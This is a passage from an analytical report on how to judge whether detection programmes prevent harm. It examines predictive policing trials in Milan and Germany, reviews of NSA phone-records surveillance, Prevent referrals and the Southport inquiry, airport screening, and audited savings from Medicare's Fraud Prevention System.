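| Fourth or later | 5.8% | 14.5% |

The two forces did about equally well on first robberies. The Polizia's advantage was about eight percentage points larger on later robberies, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

Two more checks support the result. The team waited until the next day to interview victims, so patrols had no updated forecast if a group struck twice in one day. The Polizia solved fewer than 5% of these same-day robberies but more than 15% of those committed a day later, while the Carabinieri showed no such jump. In 2010, prosecutors made the Polizia share their reports, and the gap between the forces narrowed. This is good evidence that the system helped police make arrests, though it doesn't separate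 the effect of the forecasts from that of the other information in the reports.

The weakness of the study is that it measures arrests and only calculates prevented robberies. Both forces benefit when either one puts a robber in prison, so no part of Milan can serve as the untreated area. Mastrobuoni assumed instead that a group that has begun to repeat its robberies continues until the police catch it. If the police solve a share *c* of its robberies, the group commits, on average,

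1 ÷ *c*

robberies. The Carabinieri solved 5.6% of repeat robberies, which gives about 17.8 per group. Adding ten percentage points for the software gives 6.4. The difference is about 11 robberies per group, or 935 for the groups that start in a single year. The stolen money alone would come to about €2.5 million, while the four officers who ran the system cost less than €100,000 a year.

That calculation is fragile because the 5.6% is nine solved robberies out of 161. If the true rate were 8%, the estimated number of robberies prevented per group would fall from 11 to seven. The formula also assumes that robbers never retire or move away, and that nobody takes the place of those in prison.

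Bank robberies in Milan had been rising until the software came into use in early 2008, and by 2011 they had dropped from about 1.4 to 0.5 a month per 100,000 residents. No other large Italian city had a similar rise and fall. Mastrobuoni warns that crime often falls back after a spike, and that the drop alone would be weak evidence. The arrest data strengthen the case that the software reduced robberies, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

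### Burglary alerts in Baden-Württemberg

German police have mostly used forecasts against burglary. The commercial program PRECOBS, like PredPol, relies on the tendency of one burglary to set off others nearby. When a burglary fits the pattern, the program raises an alert, and police patrol within 500 metres of it for a week.

The state of Baden-Württemberg tested a predictive policing system in and around Stuttgart and Karlsruhe in the winter of 2015–16. A Max Planck institute evaluated the pilot without a control group and couldn't tell whether it had reduced burglary. *Big Data bei der Polizei* (2017), by the state's data protection commissioner (LfDI Baden-Württemberg), summed up the evaluation as finding hardly any positive effects.

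The second pilot, in 2017–18, included an experiment in which chance decided whether an alert went to local officers or stayed with the analysts (Gerstner and Dohse, 2023, *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*). This comes close to a test of the forecast itself, because officers still responded as usual to the burglaries behind the withheld alerts. In Stuttgart, satellite data from police cars showed that police presence rose by about 180% after an alert that officers received and by about 85% after one that they didn't. In the Karlsruhe police area the figures were 31% and 23%, so the alerts had little effect on police presence there.

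The simple comparison gave contradictory results, and neither difference was statistically significant. For alerts the program raised automatically, no further burglary followed nearby in 82% of the cases passed on to officers and 67% of those withheld. For alerts an analyst raised by hand, after burglaries just outside the program's usual areas, the figures were 73% and 84%, so burglaries followed more often when officers received the alert.

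Gerstner and Dohse found an effect only after adjusting for other factors. They estimated that passing on an alert prevented about 0.29 burglaries, compared with an average of about 0.42 burglaries after a withheld alert. Adjusting for distance to the nearest main road is harmless, because an alert can't change it. But they also adjusted for the level of police presence, which the alert was supposed to raise. Holding police presence constant removes the main way an alert could work and undoes the balance that random assignment created. The unadjusted comparison is more reliable, and it shows no clear effect.

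Even if the estimate is right, each prevented burglary took roughly 270 hours of police work, based on the figure of about 79 hours per alert that officers in Stuttgart recorded. Gerstner and Dohse also couldn't check whether burglars had moved to a neighbouring town. Burglary was falling across Europe at the time, which left them few cases to study.

### Checking only the forecasts

Some of the best-known criticism of predictive policing comes from evaluators who checked forecasts against crime reports but did not measure prevention. The R Street Institute describes a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 forecasts that Geolitica (formerly PredPol) made for Plainfield, New Jersey. The forecasts almost never matched a reported crime.

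This is a serious problem for a product meant to send officers to the right place, but the figure needs a benchmark. Each forecast covers a very small area for a short time, and most such areas have no crime however the police choose them. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, where the algorithm outperformed the analyst, its boxes captured about 2.8 crimes a week across at least 140 boxes, so at most 2% of them contained a crime. To judge Plainfield's forecasts, an evaluator would need to know how often an analyst's choices, or a simple list of the blocks with the most crime last year, would have matched a crime.

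Patrols may also have deterred some of the crimes, if officers went to the boxes at all. Whatever the reason, officers who follow forecasts that almost never match a crime will spend nearly all their patrol time where nothing was going to happen, and the police have to weigh that against other uses of the time.

The Los Angeles police had used PredPol for longer than almost any other department, but their inspector general concluded that there wasn't enough data to show whether it had reduced crime. The department dropped the software in 2020, a year after it had closed Operation LASER, its programme for scoring people. Police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, were disappointed because they learned little from the software that they didn't already know. Officers in Shreveport had said much the same.

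### Legal limits in 2026

Fewer US police forces now buy forecasting as a separate product. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, has taken over Geolitica's customers and includes forecasts in a larger package of police software. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing in 2020, but the US has no general federal ban.

In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used an algorithm to pick out likely future offenders, some of them children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. Former deputies said they had orders to pressure people until they moved away or sued. Four residents sued, and in 2024 the office paid them $105,000, admitted violating residents' constitutional rights and agreed to end the programme permanently.

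Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a person's involvement in a crime. The ban generally doesn't apply to forecasts about places, such as those from PRECOBS.

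## Case reviews of counterterrorism data programmes

The best evidence on whether counterterrorism data programmes prevent attacks comes from case reviews, in which outsiders with access to secret files check an agency's claimed successes one at a time. Police in Baden-Württemberg could randomly select which burglary alerts reached local officers, but no security agency is likely to do that with bomb warnings. Attacks are also so rare that a trial would take more than a century. Comparison studies are difficult because a national surveillance programme covers the whole country at once, leaving no untreated district.

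The reviewers reconstruct the order of events in each investigation. They establish who first drew attention to the suspect, what the programme supplied and when, and whether that information changed what the investigators did. If so, they ask whether the investigators already had the information from another source or could easily have got it. For example, a suspect's phone number that a surveillance agency sends the police on Tuesday adds nothing if detectives found it on Monday, and little if the phone company would have given it to them on Wednesday.

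Even with access to the files, reviewers have to judge what would have happened without the programme. The agency also usually picks the cases, so reviewers can reject a false claim of success but are unlikely to learn of failures that were left out.

### The claim of 54 successes

In June 2013 newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a US National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Time's *Usefulness of NSA Mass Surveillance ‘Overblown’* reports that President Obama defended the NSA's surveillance by saying it had averted "at least 50 threats". The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress the same.

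The intelligence agencies backed this claim with a list of 54 events, but they claimed only that at least one of two programmes had "contributed to a success story" in each case. One, known as Section 215 after the law behind it, collected records of who called whom, when and for how long. The other, Section 702, collects the contents of calls and emails when the NSA targets a foreigner abroad. Only 12 of the 54 cases involved the phone records.

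The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US government agency, examined those 12 cases in detail, using classified briefings and answers to its follow-up questions. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how analysts started from a number they had reason to link to a terrorist group, looked up the numbers in contact with it, and then looked up the contacts of those numbers. The board sorted the results into seven kinds of help, and some cases fell under more than one.

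| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no phone contacts in the US | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about a known suspect or plot | 7 |
| Helped investigators rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Contributed directly to the disruption of a plot | 0 |

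The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Where the records added details, the FBI had nearly always obtained the same information independently.

The best-known example was a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. That September the NSA intercepted emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan whom it was already monitoring. The sender wanted advice on mixing explosives and seemed to be in a hurry. The FBI identified him as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him when he drove to New York. An imam there told Zazi that investigators had asked about him, and Zazi abandoned the plan and flew home. Agents later found bomb components in Queens and arrested him.

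The phone records contributed one new number, which belonged to Zazi's accomplice Adis Medunjanin. The FBI already knew about Medunjanin and didn't arrest him until months later. Surveillance of a single known courier uncovered the plot, which then collapsed because the authorities accidentally alerted Zazi.

The strongest example in favour of the NSA's bulk phone records programme was a terrorist financing case. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a phone in Somalia with ties to the terrorist group al-Shabaab, and found an indirect link to a number in San Diego. The FBI traced the number to Basaaly Moalin, whom it had investigated and dropped several years earlier. It reopened the case, and a court convicted Moalin and three others of sending money to al-Shabaab. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thought that the FBI might have found Moalin anyway, because his number had already come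 up in other investigations. It also doubted that the NSA needed everyone's records to find the contacts of one Somali phone, though it accepted that ordinary methods might have been slower or less likely to work.

### The dissenting members

Two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed shutting the programme down, but both wanted immediate limits on it. Cook also agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy.

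Cook objected that the majority gave too much weight to thwarted attacks. She thought a tool was also valuable if it helped investigators set priorities, check information from other sources or get "peace of mind" that a foreign plot had no American connection. This is a fair criticism of the public debate, but the majority did count those benefits, as the table shows. It concluded that they were small and that the FBI could have got most of them in other ways.

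Brand argued that the programme's usefulness might not become clear until the next large plot, when analysts would need to search years of records from several phone companies quickly. Some officials compared it to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if nobody has broken in yet. The majority replied that the programme had given no warning of the subway plot, the failed bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed car bombing in Times Square.

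The record is too short to decide between them. A programme that would stop an average of one attack every ten years has about a 50% chance of stopping none in seven years, which is roughly how long this one had run. A programme with a 50% chance of detecting any given plot would have a one in eight chance of missing all three of those plots. But a useless programme would have the same record, so Brand's argument could justify keeping almost any programme indefinitely. The argument is more persuasive when officials can describe a realistic case in which the programme would have succeeded and the alternatives would have failed.

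Khalid al-Mihdhar was one of two future September 11 hijackers whom the US authorities lost track of. In early 2000 the NSA listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man called Khalid, without knowing that he was calling from San Diego. A database of American phone records would have shown his number. Rachel Brand, a member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, concluded that the data could have been instrumental in preventing the attacks.

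The majority noted that the NSA already knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies for records of calls to and from it. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had a US visa, but didn't tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist. While he was making the calls, he was living with a longtime FBI source. A database might still have helped, because an analyst could have searched it without first persuading anyone to make a formal request. But someone would have had to act on the result, and the agencies had already failed to act on much better information.

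The majority's method undervalues tools that overlap. Suppose that email monitoring, informants and phone records would each have exposed the same ten plots. A reviewer who considers one tool at a time would find each unnecessary and credit none of them with preventing anything. Yet if the agency gave up all three, it would miss all ten plots. The board's finding is therefore a good reason to close the phone records programme while the other tools remain, but it doesn't show that surveillance as a whole prevents nothing.

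### Other reviews of phone records

The New America Foundation, a US think tank, studied how terrorism investigations began, without relying on cases chosen by the government. It examined 225 people linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda whom prosecutors had charged with terrorism since September 11. Most of the investigations began with traditional methods, such as an informant, a tip from the local community or a targeted intelligence operation, according to the study's summary on Lawfare, a national security website. According to SC Magazine's *Study NSA surveillance programs have done little to stop terrorism*, bulk phone records played a notable role in 1.8% of cases (about four people), and NSA surveillance of any kind prompted the investigation in 7.5% (about 17 people).

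The researchers used court records and news coverage, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Review Of Terrorism Cases Finds NSA Spying Helped Very Little* (2014). Prosecutors have reasons to keep secret sources out of court, so the count may be too low. It also leaves out plots abroad and plots that ended without American charges. Another post on Lawfare called the report "fatally flawed". But the board, which had seen the secret files, reached much the same view of the phone records. A review group that Obama appointed also concluded in December 2013 that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks", as quoted in the Cato Institute's *Looming expiration USA Freedom Act*.

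Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Under the replacement, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA asked them for the call records of approved suspects and their contacts. The new programme was narrower, but the NSA still received 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates, according to a 2020 review by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

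Those records led to only 15 intelligence reports, and the FBI told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that just two of them contained information it didn't already have. After one, the FBI vetted a person and decided to take no further action. The other concerned a phone number that the authorities already knew, and led to a foreign intelligence investigation (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). The programme cost about $100 million, or $50 million for each unique lead, and the NSA suspended it in early 2019 because of problems complying with the law.

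This is stronger evidence than the 2014 review in one respect. The FBI could check whether it already had the information, so the board didn't have to guess whether the FBI could have found it elsewhere. The board attributed some of the poor results to changes in technology. A suspect who sends messages through an app leaves no call record with the phone company, so a programme can lose its value even if its software and analysts are as good as before.

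### Targeted surveillance and the British review

The same board took a much more favourable view of Section 702 in a July 2014 report. It examined around 50 cases. In about 30, the surveillance had identified a previously unknown terrorist or plot, and in about 20 it had helped an existing investigation. Most of the cases concerned people and plots outside the United States. The board concluded that the programme had helped the government discover and disrupt terrorist plots.

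The contrast fits the base-rate argument, because Section 702 starts with particular people the NSA has a reason to watch. It also collects what they write and say. Agents learned from Zazi's emails that he was making explosives, which they could not have learned from a list of phone calls. But the agencies again supplied the cases, and showing that surveillance started an investigation doesn't establish that an attack would have happened without it.

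A British review also reached a more positive conclusion about bulk collection. In 2016 the government asked David Anderson, a barrister and its independent reviewer of terrorism laws, whether the security agencies needed four "bulk powers" in a bill before Parliament. His team examined about 60 case studies. It found a proven operational case for intercepting messages and collecting communications records in bulk, and for holding large sets of personal data. It found the case for hacking devices in bulk promising but not yet proven.

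The British power to collect communications records resembles the American phone programme, but the two reviews reached seemingly contradictory conclusions, largely because they applied different tests. Anderson's team gave the powers credit where the alternatives would have been slower, more dangerous, more expensive or more intrusive. The American board looked for a case in which the phone records had changed the outcome. British agencies also used bulk data for other purposes, such as countering cyberattacks and espionage, and the government hadn't asked Anderson to decide whether the benefits justified the intrusion. Bulk data can therefore be useful to an agency even if it has never been decisive in stopping an attack.

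### Screening travellers

Results should be easier to measure at airports, because officers screen millions of people and soon learn whether a search finds anything. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) spent about $900 million from 2007 on training and employing officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the scheme in 2013. It examined analyses covering more than 400 studies, which found that people who judged others by such signs did no better than chance, or only slightly better.

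The auditors also found that officers at 49 airports picked out about 61,000 passengers for extra screening over two years. The officers referred about 8,700 of these passengers to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of those picked out. Even the arrests are weak evidence of terrorism, because police often made them for reasons such as immigration offences and outstanding warrants.

The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, had run its own test comparing passengers picked by TSA officers with others chosen at random. The comparison was sound in principle, because random selection shows how often a search would find something anyway. But the officers knew which passengers they had picked on suspicion and could have searched them more thoroughly. The auditors considered the study too flawed to validate the programme and recommended that the TSA limit the programme's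 funding.

A later TSA programme, Quiet Skies, used travel histories and other data to select passengers for extra checks and sent air marshals to watch some of them in flight. In 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the TSA hadn't set the goals and measures needed to show that the programme worked. The department closed it in June 2025, saying that it cost about $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist attack. Closing it may well have been right, but that reasoning leaves out any attacks the marshals might have deterred, which nobody could count. The inspector general's criticism is stronger, because the TSA could at least have checked whether the passengers it selected were riskier than others.

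European countries compare airline booking records with police databases and with patterns of suspicious travel. According to the European Commission's 2020 review, automated checks flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019. Officials then reviewed these matches by hand and passed on 0.11% of all passengers to the police or other authorities. The EU's Court of Justice concluded in 2022 that at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. Booking records often lack a date of birth, so an innocent traveller can be mistaken for a suspect with the same name.

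One correct match in six is very good by the standards of counterterrorism, but the system has an easier task because it mostly looks for people the police already want, often for ordinary serious crimes, and an official can check a name against a file in a few minutes. The matches are evidence only of detection. To estimate prevented harm, an evaluator would need to know how many of those people the police would have caught anyway, and what the others would have done.

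### Attackers already known to the authorities

Many attackers turn out to have been known to the authorities already. Britain has an unusually detailed record of such cases because of Prevent, a programme to stop people from becoming terrorists. Its flags come from people rather than software. Schools, doctors and others refer someone they are worried about, police officers assess the referral, and a local panel of officials can then offer support such as mentoring, under a scheme called Channel. Since 2015, police have assessed more than 66,000 referrals, panels have considered over 12,850 of them, and more than 5,700 people, about one for every 12 referrals, have agreed to take part, according to the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026).

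In July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. The Southport Inquiry (2026) traced what officials had known about him. In October 2019, when he was 13, he told a children's helpline that he wanted to kill another pupil. He admitted to the police that he had carried a knife to school about ten times. Staff at his next school saw him look up school shootings and referred him to Prevent that December. Six days later he went back to his old school with a hockey stick and a kitchen knife to attack the pupil. When staff there chased him, he hit another pupil at random.

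His school referred him to Prevent twice more, and the police closed all three referrals without sending his case to a panel. In March 2022 officers found him on a bus with a knife, and he told them he had wanted to stab someone. They didn't arrest him. The inquiry concluded that a proper understanding of his history would have led to an arrest and, in all probability, a search of his home, where the police would have found the seeds he had bought to make the poison ricin.

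Detection worked repeatedly in the Southport case, where the attacker was referred three times. The inquiry mainly criticised organisations for passing his case to one another or closing it, with none taking responsibility for the danger he posed to others. In *The Southport Inquiry*, a statement to Parliament, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood added that officials had rejected him for Channel because he had no fixed ideology, although the guidance at the time did not require one. She said they had also considered each referral separately, although the three together would have been more alarming. Counter Terrorism Policing, which assessed the referrals, has accepted that it contributed to the failure.

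The inquiry found it "highly likely" that the attack would not have happened if suitable arrangements had been in place from December 2019. This judgement is better supported than most made in hindsight, when everything looks like a warning. A search could have found the seeds, and possessing them would have exposed him to serious charges. The inquiry also concluded that he would have been in care or custody if his parents had reported what they knew in the week before the attack, so officials were not the only people who could have stopped him.

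The murder of the member of Parliament Sir David Amess in 2021 is less clear. According to *Lessons for Prevent*, Anderson's (2025) review as interim Prevent commissioner, a school referred the killer, Ali Harbi Ali, in 2014. This time the panel accepted the case and arranged mentoring. Ali hid his real beliefs at the first meeting, and the planned follow-up meetings never took place. Anderson blames poor judgement and communication, but doesn't claim that more meetings would have saved Amess, who died more than five years after Ali's last contact with the programme. Some would-be terrorists will lie to a mentor, and the men behind the 2017 bombing of a London underground train and the 2019 stabbings at Fishmongers' Hall also appeared to cooperate.

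In these cases, as with the future hijackers in 2001 and the Tumbler Ridge account that OpenAI closed, somebody had already noticed the right person. More data would not have helped, and could have made matters worse if it gave the same officials more cases to assess. Prevent may now have this problem. Bro Radio's *Record number of referrals to counter terror programme as cases surge* reports more than 10,000 referrals in the year to September 2025, 39% more than a year earlier. The share that went on to receive support nearly doubled, to 18%, so panels are taking on many more people. *'Expanded' prevent system needed, says DfE boss* (Lucas, 2026) reports that an education official told the Southport Inquiry in October 2026 that the system was "not working" for schools. The inquiry's second phase, due to finish in spring 2027, will consider who should be responsible for people obsessed with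 violence but without an ideology.

### Why misses are a poor measure

These cases show where a system broke down, but not how often it does. According to Anderson, Prevent's failures make the news, while its successes are "unknowable" because the people it helped carry on with their lives. Suppose one programme works with ten people who would otherwise carry out attacks and changes the minds of eight, while another works with two such people and fails with both. The public sees two attackers from each programme and could easily conclude that both are useless, even though the first stopped eight people from carrying out attacks.

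Reviews that start from an attack also leave out the people who had similar histories and did not attack anyone. Anderson notes that very few of the people whom schools and others refer to Prevent ever turn to terrorism. If 20 of the 66,000 people referred did, that would be one in 3,300, and treating them all as likely killers would be unjust to almost everyone. The Southport attacker stood out more than most people referred. Few 13-year-olds plan to kill another pupil and then take a knife to a school to try, so officials could have watched that small group closely while affecting far fewer innocent people.

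Anderson considers it "beyond dispute" that Channel can divert some people from terrorism. He spoke to people who credited it with changing their lives, and his team checked four other cases against official files or with the mentors involved. This is good evidence that the mentoring affected those people, but weaker evidence that it prevented attacks, because even they can't know what they would have done without it. Anderson accepts that measuring the effect properly would take a control group and a long follow-up, both of which are difficult. He also accepts that a follow-up of two or three years is too short, as Ali's case shows.

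The National Audit Office, which audits the British government's spending, reached a similar position in November 2026. Its report *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) describes evidence that the programme has a positive effect on people who receive support, but calls a reduction in terrorism "inherently difficult to prove". The auditors therefore couldn't give their usual verdict on value for money. Prevent Watch, which campaigns against the programme, announced in its *PRESS STATEMENT* (2026) that the auditors had found no evidence that Prevent was effective. That overstates the finding, since the auditors did find evidence of benefits to participants, but the group is right that the Home Office has done little to evaluate Channel.

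The auditors worry that some of the 159 Channel panels in England and Wales will accept borderline cases that others would reject. This would be unfair to the people concerned, but it would let researchers compare what later happened to similar people in strict and lenient areas. Researchers would need to adjust carefully for other differences between the areas. Terrorist offences would also be too rare to compare, so they would have to use a more common outcome, such as arrests for violence.

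## Audited savings from fraud detection

Terrorism is too rare for evaluators to tell whether a programme reduces it, but fraud happens every day and its losses can be measured in money. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, pays more than a billion claims a year. Auditors can estimate how much money a detection system saved and divide it by the system's cost, but the estimate is difficult to make because they have to work out what the prevented payments would have been.

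The best-documented example is Medicare's Fraud Prevention System. The 2010 law that mandated the system also required the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) to certify its savings in each of the first three years.

### How the system flags a provider

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began using the Fraud Prevention System in June 2011. It screens claims from doctors, hospitals and equipment suppliers before Medicare pays them. GAO's *CMS Fraud Prevention System Uses Claims Analysis to Address Fraud* (2017) describes one model that looks for providers who bill for far more services in a day than others do. The system gives each suspicious provider a risk score and sends a ranked list of leads to the regional contractors who investigate fraud for CMS.

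According to HHS OIG's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Performance Measures* (2017), only nine of the system's 89 models at the end of 2015 were predictive models built from known fraud cases. Another 46 looked for unusual billing, 30 applied fixed rules and four mapped links between suspects. Searching for unusual behaviour works better against billing fraud than against terrorism, because a fraudster who bills like an honest doctor can't steal much.

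CMS officials told GAO that the agency has no authority to refuse a claim because of a high risk score alone, so the contractors must first interview patients, visit premises or read medical records. If they find evidence, CMS can suspend the provider's payments, demand money back, refer the case to law enforcement or revoke the provider's right to bill. The system automatically refuses only claims that break a payment rule, and it refused nearly 324,000 of these in fiscal year 2016.

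### From a flag to a reported saving

The contractors put a dollar value on each action. A demand for repayment counts as the amount demanded, and a revocation counts as the future payments it is assumed to prevent. CMS calls the total "identified" savings. In 2014, the third year, the contractors reported $586 million, which the auditors reduced twice.

The auditors first removed $132 million in claimed savings because the system had contributed nothing to the actions that produced them. In one case, a contractor had found a provider through its own analysis and was already acting when an analyst noticed that the system had flagged the same provider. The contractor credited the whole $981,000 to the system. This reduction left $454 million.

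The auditors then subtracted the money Medicare was unlikely to keep or recover, using CMS's estimates of how much each kind of action usually yields. The table, from HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (2015), shows the results.

| Action in year three | Identified savings | Share kept | Adjusted savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals to law enforcement | $142.3m | 6% | $8.4m |
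| Demands for repayment | $134.8m | 15% | $20.8m |
| Revoked billing rights | $135.6m | 55% | $75.2m |
| Claims held for review | $24.0m | 59% | $14.2m |
| Suspended payments | $9.8m | 96% | $9.5m |
| Automatic refusals | $7.5m | 69% | $5.1m |
| Total | $454.0m | 29% | $133.2m |

Auditors couldn't verify any savings from Medicare's Fraud Prevention System in its first year. In the second year, according to HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Identified Millions in Medicare Savings*, the audit reduced identified savings of $210.7 million to $54.2 million, a return of $1.34 for each dollar spent. In the third year, the system cost $46.9 million and returned $2.84 per dollar. CMS's own figures, based on identified savings, were $5.20 for the second year and $9.70 for the third.

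Medicare rarely recovers money it has already paid out. HHS OIG's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Its Processes* (2019) found that providers had often stopped billing, run out of money, closed or disappeared before anyone tried to collect. CMS counted $1.8 million in savings from one provider but recovered none of it. It counted $5.5 million from another, which appealed and had $3.8 million of the debt cancelled.

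The savings reported for referrals to law enforcement were even less reliable because contractors could choose how to estimate them. One contractor took the $970,000 that Medicare had paid a provider over about three years, applied a 65% error rate from an earlier, limited review, and reported a saving of about $630,000. Law enforcement declined the case. When the contractor reviewed it again, it found overpayments of about $4,000, but the $630,000 stayed in CMS's report.

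CMS answered that it would keep basing decisions about expanding the system mainly on identified savings, since recovery depends on many things outside the system's control. That is a fair defence of the software, which can't recover money from a bankrupt clinic, but a poor reason to spend more on it, because even an accurate flag is of little use if it arrives too late to recover anything. CMS later reported returns of $11 and $6.30 for fiscal years 2015 and 2016, again based on identified savings. Its report for 2017 used adjusted figures but mostly combined the system's savings with those from other work, so outsiders could no longer calculate the system's return.

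### What the adjusted figure still assumes

More than half of the certified savings in the third year, $75.2 million, came from revoking providers' billing rights. This amount is a forecast of what those providers would have received if they had kept their rights, but some would have gone out of business or lost their rights anyway. Excluding the whole amount would lower the return from $2.84 to $1.24 per dollar spent. That is too strict, since revocations surely prevent some payments, but even then the system paid for itself in 2014, provided that it was responsible for the rest of the savings.

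That condition is doubtful, because the auditors gave the system full credit whenever it had contributed to an action. In one investigation, other sources had identified the original suspects and the system added two more providers. The auditors couldn't divide the $16 million in identified savings, so they counted all of it. Investigations that were already under way when the system contributed accounted for $47.4 million of the adjusted total. Excluding them, the return would be $1.83. Excluding the revocations as well, it would be between about $0.20 and $1.24, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

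The reviewers of the American phone records programme asked whether investigators would have reached the same result without it. The Medicare auditors asked an easier question: whether the system had helped. In fiscal year 2016, 654 of the contractors' 2,986 new investigations (22%) came from the system, 47% came from tips and referrals, and 31% came from the contractors' own data analysis. Tips, referrals or the contractors' analysis would probably have led to some of the providers behind the 654 later.

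For providers that contractors would have caught anyway, the system's contribution is catching them sooner. Two contractors told GAO that the claims in their own analyses could be one or two months old, while the system analyzes new ones. If a fraudulent supplier collects $100,000 a month and a contractor would have caught it two months later, the system saves $200,000, even if CMS forecasts that the supplier would have billed for another two years. CMS had no data on how much time the system saved. Contractors said that it helped them find and sort suspects faster but generally didn't speed up investigations.

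The audited figures also leave out displacement. Contractors told GAO that some fraudsters bill for a different service after investigators catch on, and that a scheme shut down in one region may reappear in another. Medicare's total loss might then fall by much less than the savings on the original scheme. Nobody can check this, because there is no reliable estimate of total Medicare fraud. Auditors could learn more by examining random claims or leaving some flags uninvestigated, as a few agencies have done.

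### Savings that nobody could trace to a model

HHS OIG found that the system wasn't built to track savings by model, so CMS couldn't say which of the 89 models had produced the savings. CMS instead judged each model by the share of its leads that contractors considered suspicious enough to investigate. A model could therefore score well even if its leads rarely resulted in action against a provider. In fiscal year 2016, only 38% of the investigations that the system started led to such action, short of CMS's goal of 45%.

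The contractors' feedback to CMS on the models also relied on inflated figures. Over the second and third years, they reported $885 million in savings, but the auditors rejected $221 million because the system had played no part in those savings. CMS said it had told contractors to reclassify them, but some contractors said it hadn't. By then CMS had retired 26 models, mainly on the contractors' advice. Some of these decisions may have been right, but CMS didn't have the data to know. In March 2017 it launched a new version of the system, designed to trace each action to the model that prompted it.

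### Newer and larger claims

The amounts have since grown much larger. *CMS's Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (GAO, 2026) includes CMS's estimate that contractors' fraud cases prevented $11.9 billion in payments in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. CMS linked $2.06 billion of this to the Fraud Prevention System. It counts a case as linked if information from the system was used to develop the lead, even if that information made no material difference afterwards. GAO checked the data for consistency but did not independently corroborate the estimates.

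About $7 billion of the $11.9 billion came from revocations in 2024 that CMS did not link to the system. Most of that concerned one scheme, in which 15 suppliers allegedly tried to bill Medicare for more than $4 billion in urinary catheters that patients never received. CMS says it suspended payments quickly enough to stop over 99% of the money. Billing on that scale is easy to spot, and many private insurers noticed the same suppliers independently. The case is strong evidence that stopping payments early works better than trying to recover the money later, but much weaker evidence that Medicare needed sophisticated software to detect the billing.

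CMS has also begun to publish the amounts it has put on hold. According to *Crushing Fraud*, its report on 2025, CMS was holding $5.7 billion in suspended payments at the end of the year. In February, CMS (2026) listed the same $5.7 billion as suspected fraud that it had suspended. Suspensions are temporary, and CMS may have to release part of the money after investigating, so the final saving could be much smaller. A new team, the Fraud Defense Operations Center, suspended $1.8 billion in payments to 249 providers in 2025, and CMS later revoked the billing rights of 127 of them. The report doesn't give the outcome for the other 122.

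In August, CMS (2026) said that it had stopped $1.6 billion in laboratory payments since January 2025 and credited AI and other analytics. It had already paid about $276 million of this and then recouped it. In one of its examples, CMS refused $1.2 million in claims from a Texas laboratory that began billing at the end of February 2026. The laboratory changed its billing in early April to get around the controls, and CMS suspended its payments and revoked its billing rights that month. CMS also claimed $42 billion in Medicare savings for fiscal year 2025, without explaining the calculation.

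The US Treasury, which makes most federal payments, reported a similar jump. Its total for fraud and improper payments prevented or recovered rose from $652.7 million in fiscal year 2023 to more than $4 billion in 2024 (Government Executive, 2024). The breakdown in CDO Magazine attributes only $1 billion of the 2024 total to machine learning, which helped staff identify cheque fraud faster, although headlines credited AI for the rise. Another $2.5 billion came from identifying high-risk transactions, $500 million from wider screening and $180 million from changes to the payment schedule. Treasury had credited its AI process with recovering $375 million the previous year (*Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M*). It declined to give specific examples behind the 2024 figures, citing the nature of the work (The Hill, *Treasury Department uses AI to recover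 $1 billion in fraud*).

The British government announced in September 2025 that its anti-fraud teams had saved a record £480 million in the year from April 2024. More than a third of this related to fraud during the Covid-19 pandemic. Much of the pandemic work is pursuing money that the government paid out or guaranteed years earlier, so the total mixes recovery with prevention, and we can't determine from it what any detection software added.

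| Claim | Amount | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's system, year two | $54.2m | HHS OIG certified it |
| Medicare's system, year three | $133.2m | HHS OIG certified it |
| Medicare fraud cases, 2022–24 | $11.9bn | GAO reported it without corroborating it |
| Medicare laboratory payments, 2025–26 | $1.6bn | CMS's own figure |
| All Medicare savings, 2025 | $42bn | CMS's own figure |
| US Treasury, 2024 | Over $4bn | Treasury's own figure |
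| British government, 2024–25 | £480m | The government's own figure |

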